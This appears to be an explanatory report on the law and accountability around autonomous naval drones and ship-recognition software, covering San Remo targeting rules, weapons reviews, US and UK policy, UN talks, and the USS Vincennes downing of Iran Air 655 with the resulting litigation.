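A breach does not immediately make the vessel a lawful target. If a coastal fishing boat refuses inspection, for example, an attacker must still satisfy all of these conditions:

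- Diverting or capturing the boat is not feasible.
- No other method of military control is available.
- The breach is grave enough that the boat has become, or may reasonably be assumed to be, a military objective.
- The expected harm to civilians is not disproportionate to the military advantage.

An attacker must also warn a hospital ship before attacking it and, where appropriate, give it time to comply. Larger fishing vessels that work far from the coast are not on the list, but they are in private or commercial service, so they count as civilian unless they become military objectives. A detector that labels every fishing vessel "fishing boat" doesn't separate those on the list from those that aren't.

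Real fishing boats remain protected even though the Houthis have used explosive fishing skiffs. Attacking while pretending to be a civilian vessel is unlawful (lawyers call it perfidy), and those who did it bear the guilt.

### What a correct class label leaves open

Even if software correctly labels a ship "tanker", whether she may be attacked also depends on what she is doing. A tanker carrying crude oil to a civilian refinery is normally a civilian object, but the same ship may be a military objective if she is refuelling an enemy frigate the next day. Paragraph 60 of the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, 1995) lists activities that may make a merchant ship a military objective, including replenishing warships, laying mines, cutting undersea cables and carrying troops.

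| Correct label | A fact that could make an attack lawful | A fact that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy frigate | None needed beyond her being an enemy warship in an armed conflict | She has surrendered or lies in neutral waters |
| Enemy tanker | She is refuelling warships | She is engaged only in ordinary trade |
| Coastal fishing boat | Her crew is laying mines, and capture is not feasible | Her crew is only fishing |
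| Passenger ship | She is carrying troops | She carries only civilian passengers |

Lawyers disagree about whether a navy may attack a tanker whose oil exports pay for the enemy's war but which supplies no military unit. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations allows attacks on enemy merchant ships integrated into the enemy's "war-sustaining" effort, which could include such a tanker. Many lawyers reject this standard because the San Remo test requires a contribution to military action. Two allied navies using the same software could therefore agree on what a ship is but disagree on whether they may sink it.

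**Neutral merchant ships** have stronger protection. Under paragraph 67 of the San Remo Manual, suspected contraband, meaning goods that help the enemy's war effort, justifies an attack only if there are reasonable grounds for the suspicion and the crew, after a warning, intentionally and clearly refuses to stop or resists search. Other grounds for attack include fighting for the enemy, acting as an auxiliary to its forces, and sailing under convoy of its warships, but having a gun on deck is not enough by itself.

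A camera might show that a ship did not slow down after a radio call, and radar would show this better. Neither shows whether anyone aboard heard the call or whether the ship's engine controls had failed. The attacker needs a record of the warning and the response, which an image classifier's label doesn't contain.

Under the 1936 Procès-Verbal, a warship may not sink a merchant ship before putting her passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless she persistently refuses to stop or actively resists search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather and the nearness of land or another vessel make them safe. A one-way attack craft has no room for the merchant ship's crew, so it is poorly suited to enforcing a blockade. Lawyers disagree on how far this rule still limits attacks on merchant ships that have become military objectives.

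**Surrender** also changes a ship's legal status without changing its type. The US Navy's handbook lists signs such as lowering the flag, hoisting a white one, stopping the engines and taking to lifeboats. A white flag 1.5 metres wide and four kilometres away would span about seven pixels on the thermal camera with a 2-degree lens described earlier. The camera records heat rather than colour, so the flag would probably look like any other piece of cloth.

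Missiles in flight can't respond to a white flag either, and they are not all unlawful for that reason. But a sea drone can follow a ship for far longer than a missile flies. The longer it can wait before striking, the more likely the crew is to surrender first, and the stronger the case for including a means of detecting surrender or calling off the attack.

The ship's position must also be verified, because paragraphs 14 to 16 of the San Remo Manual forbid attacks in neutral waters. If jamming shifts a craft's satellite-derived position by two kilometres near a boundary, the craft could recognise the right frigate and still attack the ship in a neutral state's territorial sea.

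### Feasible precautions

Paragraph 46 of the manual requires everyone who plans, decides on or executes an attack to gather what information they feasibly can about civilian objects in the area and to do everything feasible to limit the attack to military objectives. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

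A 1996 treaty protocol on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Suppose an operator doubts whether a boat is a fishing boat and could send a small aerial drone to look inside it, which would take four minutes. If the boat is drifting 20 kilometres away, the flight is clearly feasible. If it is one kilometre away and heading for the operator's ship at 30 knots, it will arrive in about 65 seconds and the drone will be too late, even though the software, the picture and the confidence score may be the same as in the first case.

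That is the main reason the law sets no permitted error rate. The duty concerns what people do before each attack, with the information and time they have. A navy can't treat a tested error rate of 1 percent as permission to sink one wrong ship in a hundred. If a two-minute check would have revealed a mistake at little risk, skipping it can breach the duty even when the software is nearly always right. But an attack on the wrong ship is not automatically unlawful if people took all feasible precautions and had reasonable grounds for their belief.

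Error rates still matter a great deal, because paragraph 42 forbids weapons that people do not or cannot direct at a specific military objective. Earlier, software with 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate was wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms in a strait with one hostile boat among 200. A weapon that attacked on every alarm there would be very hard to defend. In an area with 50 enemy warships and two harmless vessels, the same software would on average flag

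0.95 × 50 = 47.5 warships and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 harmless vessels

and more than 99 percent of its flags would be correct. A lawyer might approve its use in the second area and reject it in the first. There is no agreed percentage between them at which an attack becomes lawful.

An attacker must have reasonable grounds to consider a vessel a military objective before proportionality, the weighing of military advantage against civilian harm, applies. A navy therefore cannot decide whether to attack by weighing the gain from sinking the right ship against the loss from sinking a wrong one, as in the threshold formula for software that abstains. That calculation would allow an attack on a probably civilian vessel if the possible gain were large enough.

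Under paragraph 58, if there is **doubt** whether an exempt vessel is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Additional Protocol I has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes. The United States long disputed that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 the Pentagon changed its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for doubt. There can be serious doubt about a boat that scores 0.84 for "patrol boat" if it is trailing nets, and a much lower score may not matter if a patrol has watched the boat leave an enemy base.

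### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, "in some or all circumstances", of any new weapon or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require governments to publish the result, so outsiders seldom learn how a review dealt with recognition errors. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

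A missile's design will stay much the same for years after its legal review, but recognition software may change every week. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons as well as new ones, but the guide predates software that engineers can retrain in hours.

| What the reviewer needs to know | What retraining could change |
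|---|---|
| Whether the software finds ships, names their type or chooses targets | A new class such as "tanker" could extend a weapon against warships to merchant ships |
| Errors by type of vessel, waters and weather | The measured rates may no longer hold |
| Where the training pictures came from and who labelled them | Hurried crews may add wrong labels |
| The score threshold and the rules for lost tracks | If scores rise, the old threshold may let through more mistakes |
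| Who may release an update, and after what tests | Boats on the same patrol may carry different versions |

A full review of every version is unrealistic if a new one appears each day. A more practical approach would be to review the update process and approve it within limits. Engineers could then retrain the software on new pictures of known warship types, provided that each version passed a fixed set of tests. Adding a target class, lowering the threshold or moving to crowded waters would require a new legal review. A small update can still cause a rare but serious error that the tests don't cover, so the reviewer would also need reports of mistakes made in service and the power to suspend approval.

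The US directive requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates, but the Pentagon is also pushing for faster reviews of some weapons. Its September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. The memorandum does not cover anti-ship weapons. If the Pentagon applied the same approach to them, whether a retrained system got a new safety review would depend largely on whether retraining counted as a material change.

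Monitoring after deployment is also uncertain. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few for a general estimate. Still, a reviewer who approves software on condition that someone watches for a decline in performance needs to know whether anyone will.

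### Uncrewed vessels as warships

Article 29 of the Law of the Sea Convention defines a warship, and the San Remo Manual uses nearly the same definition. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry the external marks of a warship of that nationality. It must also be commanded by a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew" under regular armed forces discipline. A USV can easily meet the first two conditions, but lawyers disagree about whether it can meet the other two.

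Read literally, the definition of a warship excludes a boat with nobody aboard, because it has no crew. Supporters of a broader reading point to the definition's purpose. It goes back to 1907 rules on converting merchant ships into warships, when states wanted to keep private raiders from fighting at sea and to put every warship under disciplined people who answer to a government. A naval crew that steers a USV from shore can serve that purpose as well as one on the bridge.

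The broader reading is persuasive for a boat under constant remote control. It is harder to apply to a boat that patrols alone for two weeks, or to an officer who nominally commands forty boats but can examine only one or two at a time. Even if the officer's name is on the service list, whether he really commands each boat depends on what he can learn about it and whether he can stop it.

The answer matters because, under the traditional law, only warships and military aircraft may exercise the rights of a belligerent at sea, including stopping and capturing merchant ships. If a USV is not a warship, it may count as a naval auxiliary, which the enemy may attack but which traditionally may not attack others. Another solution is to treat the USV as a weapon of the unit that launched it. This suits a one-way attack craft, which is used like a torpedo and so would not need a commissioned officer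 aboard, better than it suits a boat that fires missiles and returns to port.

Shore batteries aren't warships but may lawfully fire at enemy ships, so it would be odd if a shore unit could launch a missile from a beach but not an explosive boat. The strict rule therefore seems stronger for stopping and searching ships than for attacks by one-way craft. A USV has nobody aboard to inspect a freighter's cargo, so the navy has to send people when the law calls for a search.

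A USV that qualified as a warship could still attack only military objectives, and the people who sent a USV that did not qualify would still have to take precautions.

### American and British policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is still, as far as is publicly known, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). An official who presented the directive told Breaking Defense that it prohibits no particular weapon system. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of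 war.

Pentagon policy can be stricter than the law. In the 2012 version quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an "unintended engagement" includes damage to objects that the operators did not intend to target. Suppose an operator approves an attack on one enemy frigate, but the weapon switches to tracking a second frigate and hits it. The strike may be lawful because both ships are warships, but the Pentagon could still treat it as a failure because the operator had chosen the first one.

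Unless exempt, autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The Pentagon can waive this review for urgent military needs. Congress has since added to the 2026 defence act a section on notification of such waivers, along with provisions on legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

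The presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the directive to be updated within 90 days, but that deadline passed on 3 September and no revised text was publicly known by early December. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires a review every year after that. It is unclear from the order whether the new text will be stricter or looser. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is meanwhile preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to start operating by October 2027.

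The Pentagon also now wants vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If a contract sets no narrower limits, the law of targeting and the department's own rules become the main restraints on how the navy uses the software.

In a 2022 policy paper that also applies to the Royal Navy, Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can consist of limits set in advance as well as live supervision, so Britain, like the United States, does not require a person to approve every strike. Unlike the United States, Britain is bound by Article 36. Under both countries' policies, someone must still make the difficult judgment of what is appropriate for a particular weapon in particular waters.

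### The UN talks

In November 2026, governments failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They were meeting in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They gave an expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

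On 4 September the group adopted a report by consensus that included elements of a possible instrument but left the instrument's legal form undecided, as its chair explained in a United Nations transcript. Earlier in the year, some participants had objected that the draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). That language matters for recognition software because a duty to use reliable weapons would require states to ask how often the software picks the wrong ship and in what conditions.

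Support for new rules is broad, though the published counts measure different things. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Around 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations. Ukraine, which has used sea drones more than any other state, supported a protocol or was at least open to one (LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026)).

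The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In earlier talks, American and Russian delegates argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and the United States has added that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. Existing law does apply, as the rules on merchant ships and precautions show, but its standards of feasibility and reasonable belief leave each state to decide how well its software must work. States rarely publish evidence of how well it does work. Autonomy may prove more accurate for some tasks, such as following a marked warship through jamming, but there is little public evidence so far that it is more accurate at choosing targets in mixed traffic.

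The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Weapons aimed at ships would mostly fall under the restrictions, even though ships have crews. In a 2021 position paper, the ICRC suggested limiting such weapons to objects that are military objectives by their nature, and restricting where and for how long they may operate. Within these limits, software could still attack an enemy frigate, but it could not decide by itself that a tanker or fishing boat had lost its protection, because that depends on the vessel's use rather than its nature.

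The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russian procedural objections had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. It also reports calls for states to consider negotiating outside the UN framework. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way. Supporters could agree on stricter rules sooner, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.

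## Who can be held to account when the wrong vessel is hit?

A state may have to pay for a mistaken attack, but its officers seldom commit a crime unless they knew what they were hitting. US law largely shields weapons manufacturers from claims that arise in combat. The best-documented precedent is from 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The Navy's inquiry established most of the facts. The Navy disciplined nobody, and the United States paid $61.8 million in a 1996 settlement.

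In a hypothetical armed conflict, an operator ashore approves an attack by an explosive USV on an enemy patrol boat. Half a minute later, the patrol boat and a neutral state's fishing boat both pass behind an anchored freighter. The tracker assigns the patrol boat's track to the fishing boat (an identity switch), and the radio link fails. The USV follows the fishing boat and kills four fishermen, while the operator's screen still shows the approved track.

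### The state that sent the boat

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001, and courts treat most of them as customary international law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

The strike is easy to attribute to the state. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so whatever they do on duty counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their orders. The operator and the commander used the USV as a weapon, so the strike is still the state's conduct even if the software was at fault. If a company's employees had steered the boat, the fishermen's government would have to show that the employees acted on the navy's instructions or exercised official powers.

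A state that has breached international law must make full reparation. For the fishing boat, that would mean compensation for the deaths, the hull and the lost income. It could also include an acknowledgement, an apology, an inquiry or disciplinary action.

Under Article 31 of the Law of the Sea Convention, the state whose flag a government USV flies is responsible for damage to a coastal state if the USV broke the coastal state's rules on passage, the convention itself or other international law. Article 42 has a similar rule for straits. Both articles cover non-commercial government ships as well as warships, so it matters less here whether a USV can be a warship. The claimant must still prove a breach, so the flag state doesn't have to pay for every accident. On the high seas, the general rules apply.

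If a naval drone hits a fishing boat by mistake, the fishermen's families usually can't bring an international claim against the state responsible. The boat's flag state can claim for the vessel and everyone aboard, but it needs a court or tribunal whose jurisdiction both states have accepted. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has compulsory procedures for settling disputes, but states may exclude military activities from them, and the United States hasn't joined the convention. Foreign courts seldom help either, because states are generally immune there for what their armed forces do in war.

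### Whether a reasonable mistake is a breach

Lawyers disagree about whether the state has broken the law if its forces honestly and reasonably believed they were attacking a patrol boat.

Those who argue that a mistaken hit does not always breach the law of war point to its wording. It forbids *directing* an attack at civilians, which implies aiming at them, and requires only *feasible* precautions. If every mistaken hit were a breach, a navy that had checked everything it could would be in the same legal position as one that had checked nothing.

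Their opponents reply that state responsibility does not generally depend on fault. The Commission's list of excuses includes force majeure and necessity, but not mistake. They also argue that the state, not the fishermen, should bear the loss, because the state chose the weapon and gained from using it. Their argument is stronger when the boat is neutral, because the attack may also breach the ban on using force against other states. In another case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice in 2003 called the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective".

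The first view seems closer to the wording of the targeting rules, but it doesn't clear the state in every case. The operator's mistake may have been reasonable, since nothing on the screen revealed the switch. But if the navy's own trials had shown that the tracker often switches vessels after a gap of more than ten seconds, and the navy had deployed it without an abort rule, a court could find that the state failed to take feasible precautions even though the operator did nothing wrong. The state is responsible for the work of its test office as well as its operators.

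### Crimes by operators and commanders

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, which means the accused must have meant to carry out the act, and must have either meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it removes that intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

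The operator in the hypothetical case approved an attack on a patrol boat and did not know that a fishing boat had taken its place, so the operator could not be convicted of this crime. If the link had worked and the operator had seen fishermen hauling nets but let the attack continue, the operator would probably have had the required knowledge.

The difficult case lies between these two. Suppose the operator saw the box jump between two boats, realised it might now be on the wrong one, and did nothing. That is recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that a reckless attack on civilians could count as a wilful one. ICC judges at first disagreed about whether accepting a risk was enough, but later decisions have required virtual certainty that the result would follow. The operator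 could therefore be guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's law but not under the ICC's.

Error rates complicate the question for a commander. Suppose tests show that 4 percent of attacks will hit a wrong vessel. For any single attack, the commander expects the right vessel to be hit. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance of at least one wrong hit is

1 − 0.96<sup>100</sup> = 0.98

so the commander is almost certain that it will happen sometime. A prosecutor could argue that this is knowledge of what will follow in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that every weapon misses sometimes. The defence has the better argument under the ICC's current approach, though a commander who went on launching these craft into a fishing fleet would find it harder to claim that each attack was aimed at a warship.

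Under the doctrine of **command responsibility** in Article 28, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30's, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator lacked the required intent, the operator committed no crime for which the commander could be liable under Article 28.

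The ICC could have jurisdiction even if the attacking state is not a member, because it may try crimes committed aboard a vessel registered in a member state. It would still be unlikely to take up a single mistaken strike, since it concentrates on grave and large-scale crimes.

### Discipline and personal lawsuits

Military law can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. A US court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for negligently failing to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. British service law also makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. Commanders can also take milder measures, such as a reprimand or removal from a post. A disciplinary case would be fairly simple if an order required operators to compare images from before and after every tracking gap, and the operator skipped this while the link was working. Without such an order,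 a prosecutor would have to prove what a careful operator would have done.

American officers once had to pay for some mistakes themselves. During an undeclared naval war with France, Captain Little of the US Navy seized a Danish ship on the Navy secretary's orders. According to the majority opinion in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court held him liable in 1804 because the orders exceeded the president's legal powers, even though he had acted with "pure intention". Today, under a federal statute, people who claim that a government employee was negligent at work must sue the government instead. The fishermen's families would therefore gain little by suing the operator.

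### Procurement and test officials

The officials who bought and tested the tracker are further removed from the deaths. The ICC could convict one of them as an accomplice only with proof that someone else had committed a crime and that the official had contributed to it on purpose. A poor choice of supplier or an incomplete test wouldn't meet that standard. The statute that protects operators from personal lawsuits also protects these officials.

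Officials can be held to account for what they wrote and approved. One who knowingly certified a test that never took place could face prosecution for making a false statement. Similar rules apply to suppliers' staff. In 2022, an American court sentenced a foundry's former head of metallurgy to two and a half years in prison for falsifying strength tests on steel for Navy submarines. Honest misjudgments are more a matter for inspectors general and congressional committees, which can question officials and publish findings but can't award compensation.

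An official who records a known weakness in the recognition system and accepts the risk leaves much more evidence that can be used against the state than one who never asked for the error rate. A navy that punished only documented decisions would give officials a reason not to document them.

### The manufacturer

Under ordinary product liability law, a company may have to pay for injuries caused by a defect in a product's design or manufacture, or by a missing warning. The fishermen's families could argue that a safer design was available, such as one that aborts the attack when two boats disappear behind a ship. They could also argue that the company knew about identity switches and did not warn the navy. The tracker's tendency to switch identities would normally be a design defect, because every copy contains the same instructions. Installing a corrupted copy on one boat would be closer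 to a manufacturing defect.

American military suppliers have a special defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The court reasoned that a company shouldn't have to pay for a design the government had chosen. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts then struggled over whether the defence also covers manufacturing defects.

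The defence has three conditions, which the Supreme Court restated in 2026. The table applies them to the tracker.

| Condition | Evidence that would help the manufacturer | Evidence that would help the families |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved precise specifications | The navy approved the rule for keeping lost tracks | The contract required only a certain recall |
| The equipment conformed to them | Tests show that the tracker followed the rule | The tracker kept lost tracks for longer than the rule allowed |
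| The supplier warned the government of the dangers | It reported the identity switches it had found | It had found them and kept quiet |

The first condition will often be the hardest for a supplier of recognition software to meet. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer could add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so it remains liable if it leaves the feature out. A navy that orders "95 percent recall" has likewise specified only performance. It never chose the millions of connection strengths in the network, and no official could have told from reading them how the software would fail.

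US law also bars many claims arising from combat, and the families of the people killed by the Vincennes were among the first to test how far this protects manufacturers.

### How USS Vincennes shot down an airliner

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

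Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

| | What the Aegis tapes show | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, through 12,370 feet just before the order to fire | Descending |
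| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing, with later recollections of 445 to 450 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.37 nautical miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

The Mode II reply was probably genuine but came from a different aircraft. A crewman selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the device that read transponder replies stayed pointed at the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals a long way that day, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. The crewman announced a possible F-14, and the label stayed with the track although the ship never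 received the Mode II reply again.

Fogarty could not fully explain the reports that the aircraft was descending. The console of the petty officer who kept repeating them should have shown it climbing. He may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit new information to what they already expect. Several men remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. According to the inquiry, one of them was remembering the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was already falling.

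A mix-up over track numbers may have contributed. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. USS Sides, a frigate nearby, labelled it 4131, and the computers correctly merged the two records under 4131. A British ship's data link then gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. One operator on the Vincennes briefly called up 4474, and its record showed a speed of 448 knots, close to the wrong speeds crew members later remembered. Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. Someone may still have looked up the old number and read the wrong aircraft's data.

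The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The large displays in front of him couldn't show changes in altitude, so he relied on what his crew told him. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the Sides, two men remembered judging it to be a flight carrying pilgrims. They said they had reported this to an officer, who did not remember hearing it.

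The Aegis combat system measured the airliner's altitude and speed correctly, but people had to identify the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the inquiry that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Some accounts, including the one by Kahn and colleagues cited earlier, are therefore misleading when they say that the crew rejected the system's correct identification.

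### What the Navy's inquiry decided

Fogarty found that no US naval personnel had been negligent or culpable. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into an area of fighting. He also judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* had already reported, citing leaks, that the operators rather than the system were blamed in the findings.

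General George Crist, who had appointed Fogarty, was harder on the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. Crist wrote that a glance at his console would have shown the officer that the aircraft was climbing. The officer had testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crist's command issued an administrative censure, a formal criticism that falls short of a criminal charge. Another copy of the file released by the Department of Defense includes a memorandum telling Crist to withdraw the censure, but omits the name of the person censured. The defence secretary and Crowe then announced that no officers or sailors would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Instead, they promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. In 1990, Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his service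 in command of the ship.

The inquiry's facts are more reliable than its judgment on blame. The tapes contradicted the Navy's witnesses, and Fogarty published the contradictions. His team also corrected Crowe, who had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor (Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). But Fogarty worked for Crist's command, which had been in charge of the operation, so he was in effect judging colleagues. The finding of no negligence is also hard to reconcile with Crist's remark that the adviser could have discovered the error by looking at his own screen.

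### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran first asked the UN's civil aviation organisation to condemn the United States. Iran was unhappy with the response and went to the International Court of Justice, relying at first on two aviation treaties, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In August 1994, before any hearing on jurisdiction, the two governments told the court they were negotiating. They signed the settlement in February 1996.

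The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the 248 Iranians who died on the airliner, according to the text filed with the International Court of Justice. This came to $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The remaining $70 million settled separate claims, some of them over money in bank accounts, according to a document of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996).

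The court then removed the case from its list (International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996)) without ruling on whether the shooting had breached international law. The best-known case of mistaken identity at sea therefore left the dispute over reasonable mistakes unsettled.

The US president had offered the families *ex gratia* payments much earlier, soon after the shooting. Such payments are voluntary and admit no legal duty. *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, a legal opinion for the US government, describes the offer as humanitarian and considers which public fund could pay for it. A similar offer would probably be the quickest source of money for the families of the four fishermen, but they would have no right to it and could not use it to prove that the navy had done wrong.

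### Why the families lost in *Koohi*

Heirs of some of the victims sued in California, accusing the government of operating the ship negligently and the companies that built Aegis of designing it badly. The appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), in an opinion by Judge Reinhardt.

The court first held that judges may hear such a case. It relied on *The Paquete Habana* (1900), in which the Supreme Court ordered the return of two Spanish fishing boats that the US Navy seized in wartime. A third judge, Andrew Kleinfeld, disagreed on this point. He noted that in the 1900 case the government itself had brought the boats before the court, and he thought judges should not review how the military fights.

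The claim against the government failed because of sovereign immunity, the rule that people may sue a government only where it has consented. Congress has consented to many negligence claims, but not to those arising from the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. The plaintiffs could point out that Congress had never declared war on Iran. Reinhardt held that a significant series of armed clashes with another state's forces was enough. He gave three reasons for the exception:

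- Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle.
- War harms countless innocent people, and it would make little sense to compensate only the few whom American negligence had harmed.
- Few Americans would want to punish service members for acts they took to save their own lives.

The second reason is the weakest. Other victims' lack of compensation doesn't explain why these families should also go without.

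The exception applies however badly the military performs. According to Reinhardt, it makes no difference whether the forces hit the intended target, or "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". An identity switch would therefore not help the fishermen's families in a claim against the US government. They would have a better chance if the accident had happened in a peacetime exercise, like the one in which a Harpoon hit the Jag Vivek in 1988, though other immunities might then apply.

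The companies had no sovereign immunity, but the court protected them with the same exception. It held that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people the military directs force against, and that making manufacturers pay would create such a duty indirectly. Because the case ended without a trial, no jury examined the displays or decided whether Aegis had a design defect.

The lawsuits did bring out conflicting statements about the ship's location. Its crew had said in a radio warning that it was in international waters, but a footnote in *Koohi* records that the Justice Department later told the International Court of Justice that the ship was in Iranian waters at the time.

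### Claims against manufacturers after *Hencely*

In April 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely* narrowed the protection for contractors. A Taliban operative who worked under the contractor Fluor had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and wounded a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. A lower court threw out Hencely's lawsuit because the attack arose from combat operations. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, reasoning that Fluor was not carrying out a military decision when it disobeyed the military's instructions.

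The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) concludes that the ruling overrides broader protections that several appeals courts had granted, and that Congress could restore them. The majority opinion doesn't mention *Koohi*, so the older case's authority is now uncertain.

The manufacturer of the USV's tracker would argue that *Koohi* still applies because the navy launched the USV as an act of force, whereas nobody in the US military had targeted Hencely, an American soldier. The families' best reply would be that the contract required the software to abort after losing its target, and it failed to do so. The error would then be the company's own, like Fluor's. If the navy had instead approved the long tracking gap to get more hits, the company would have a strong defence.

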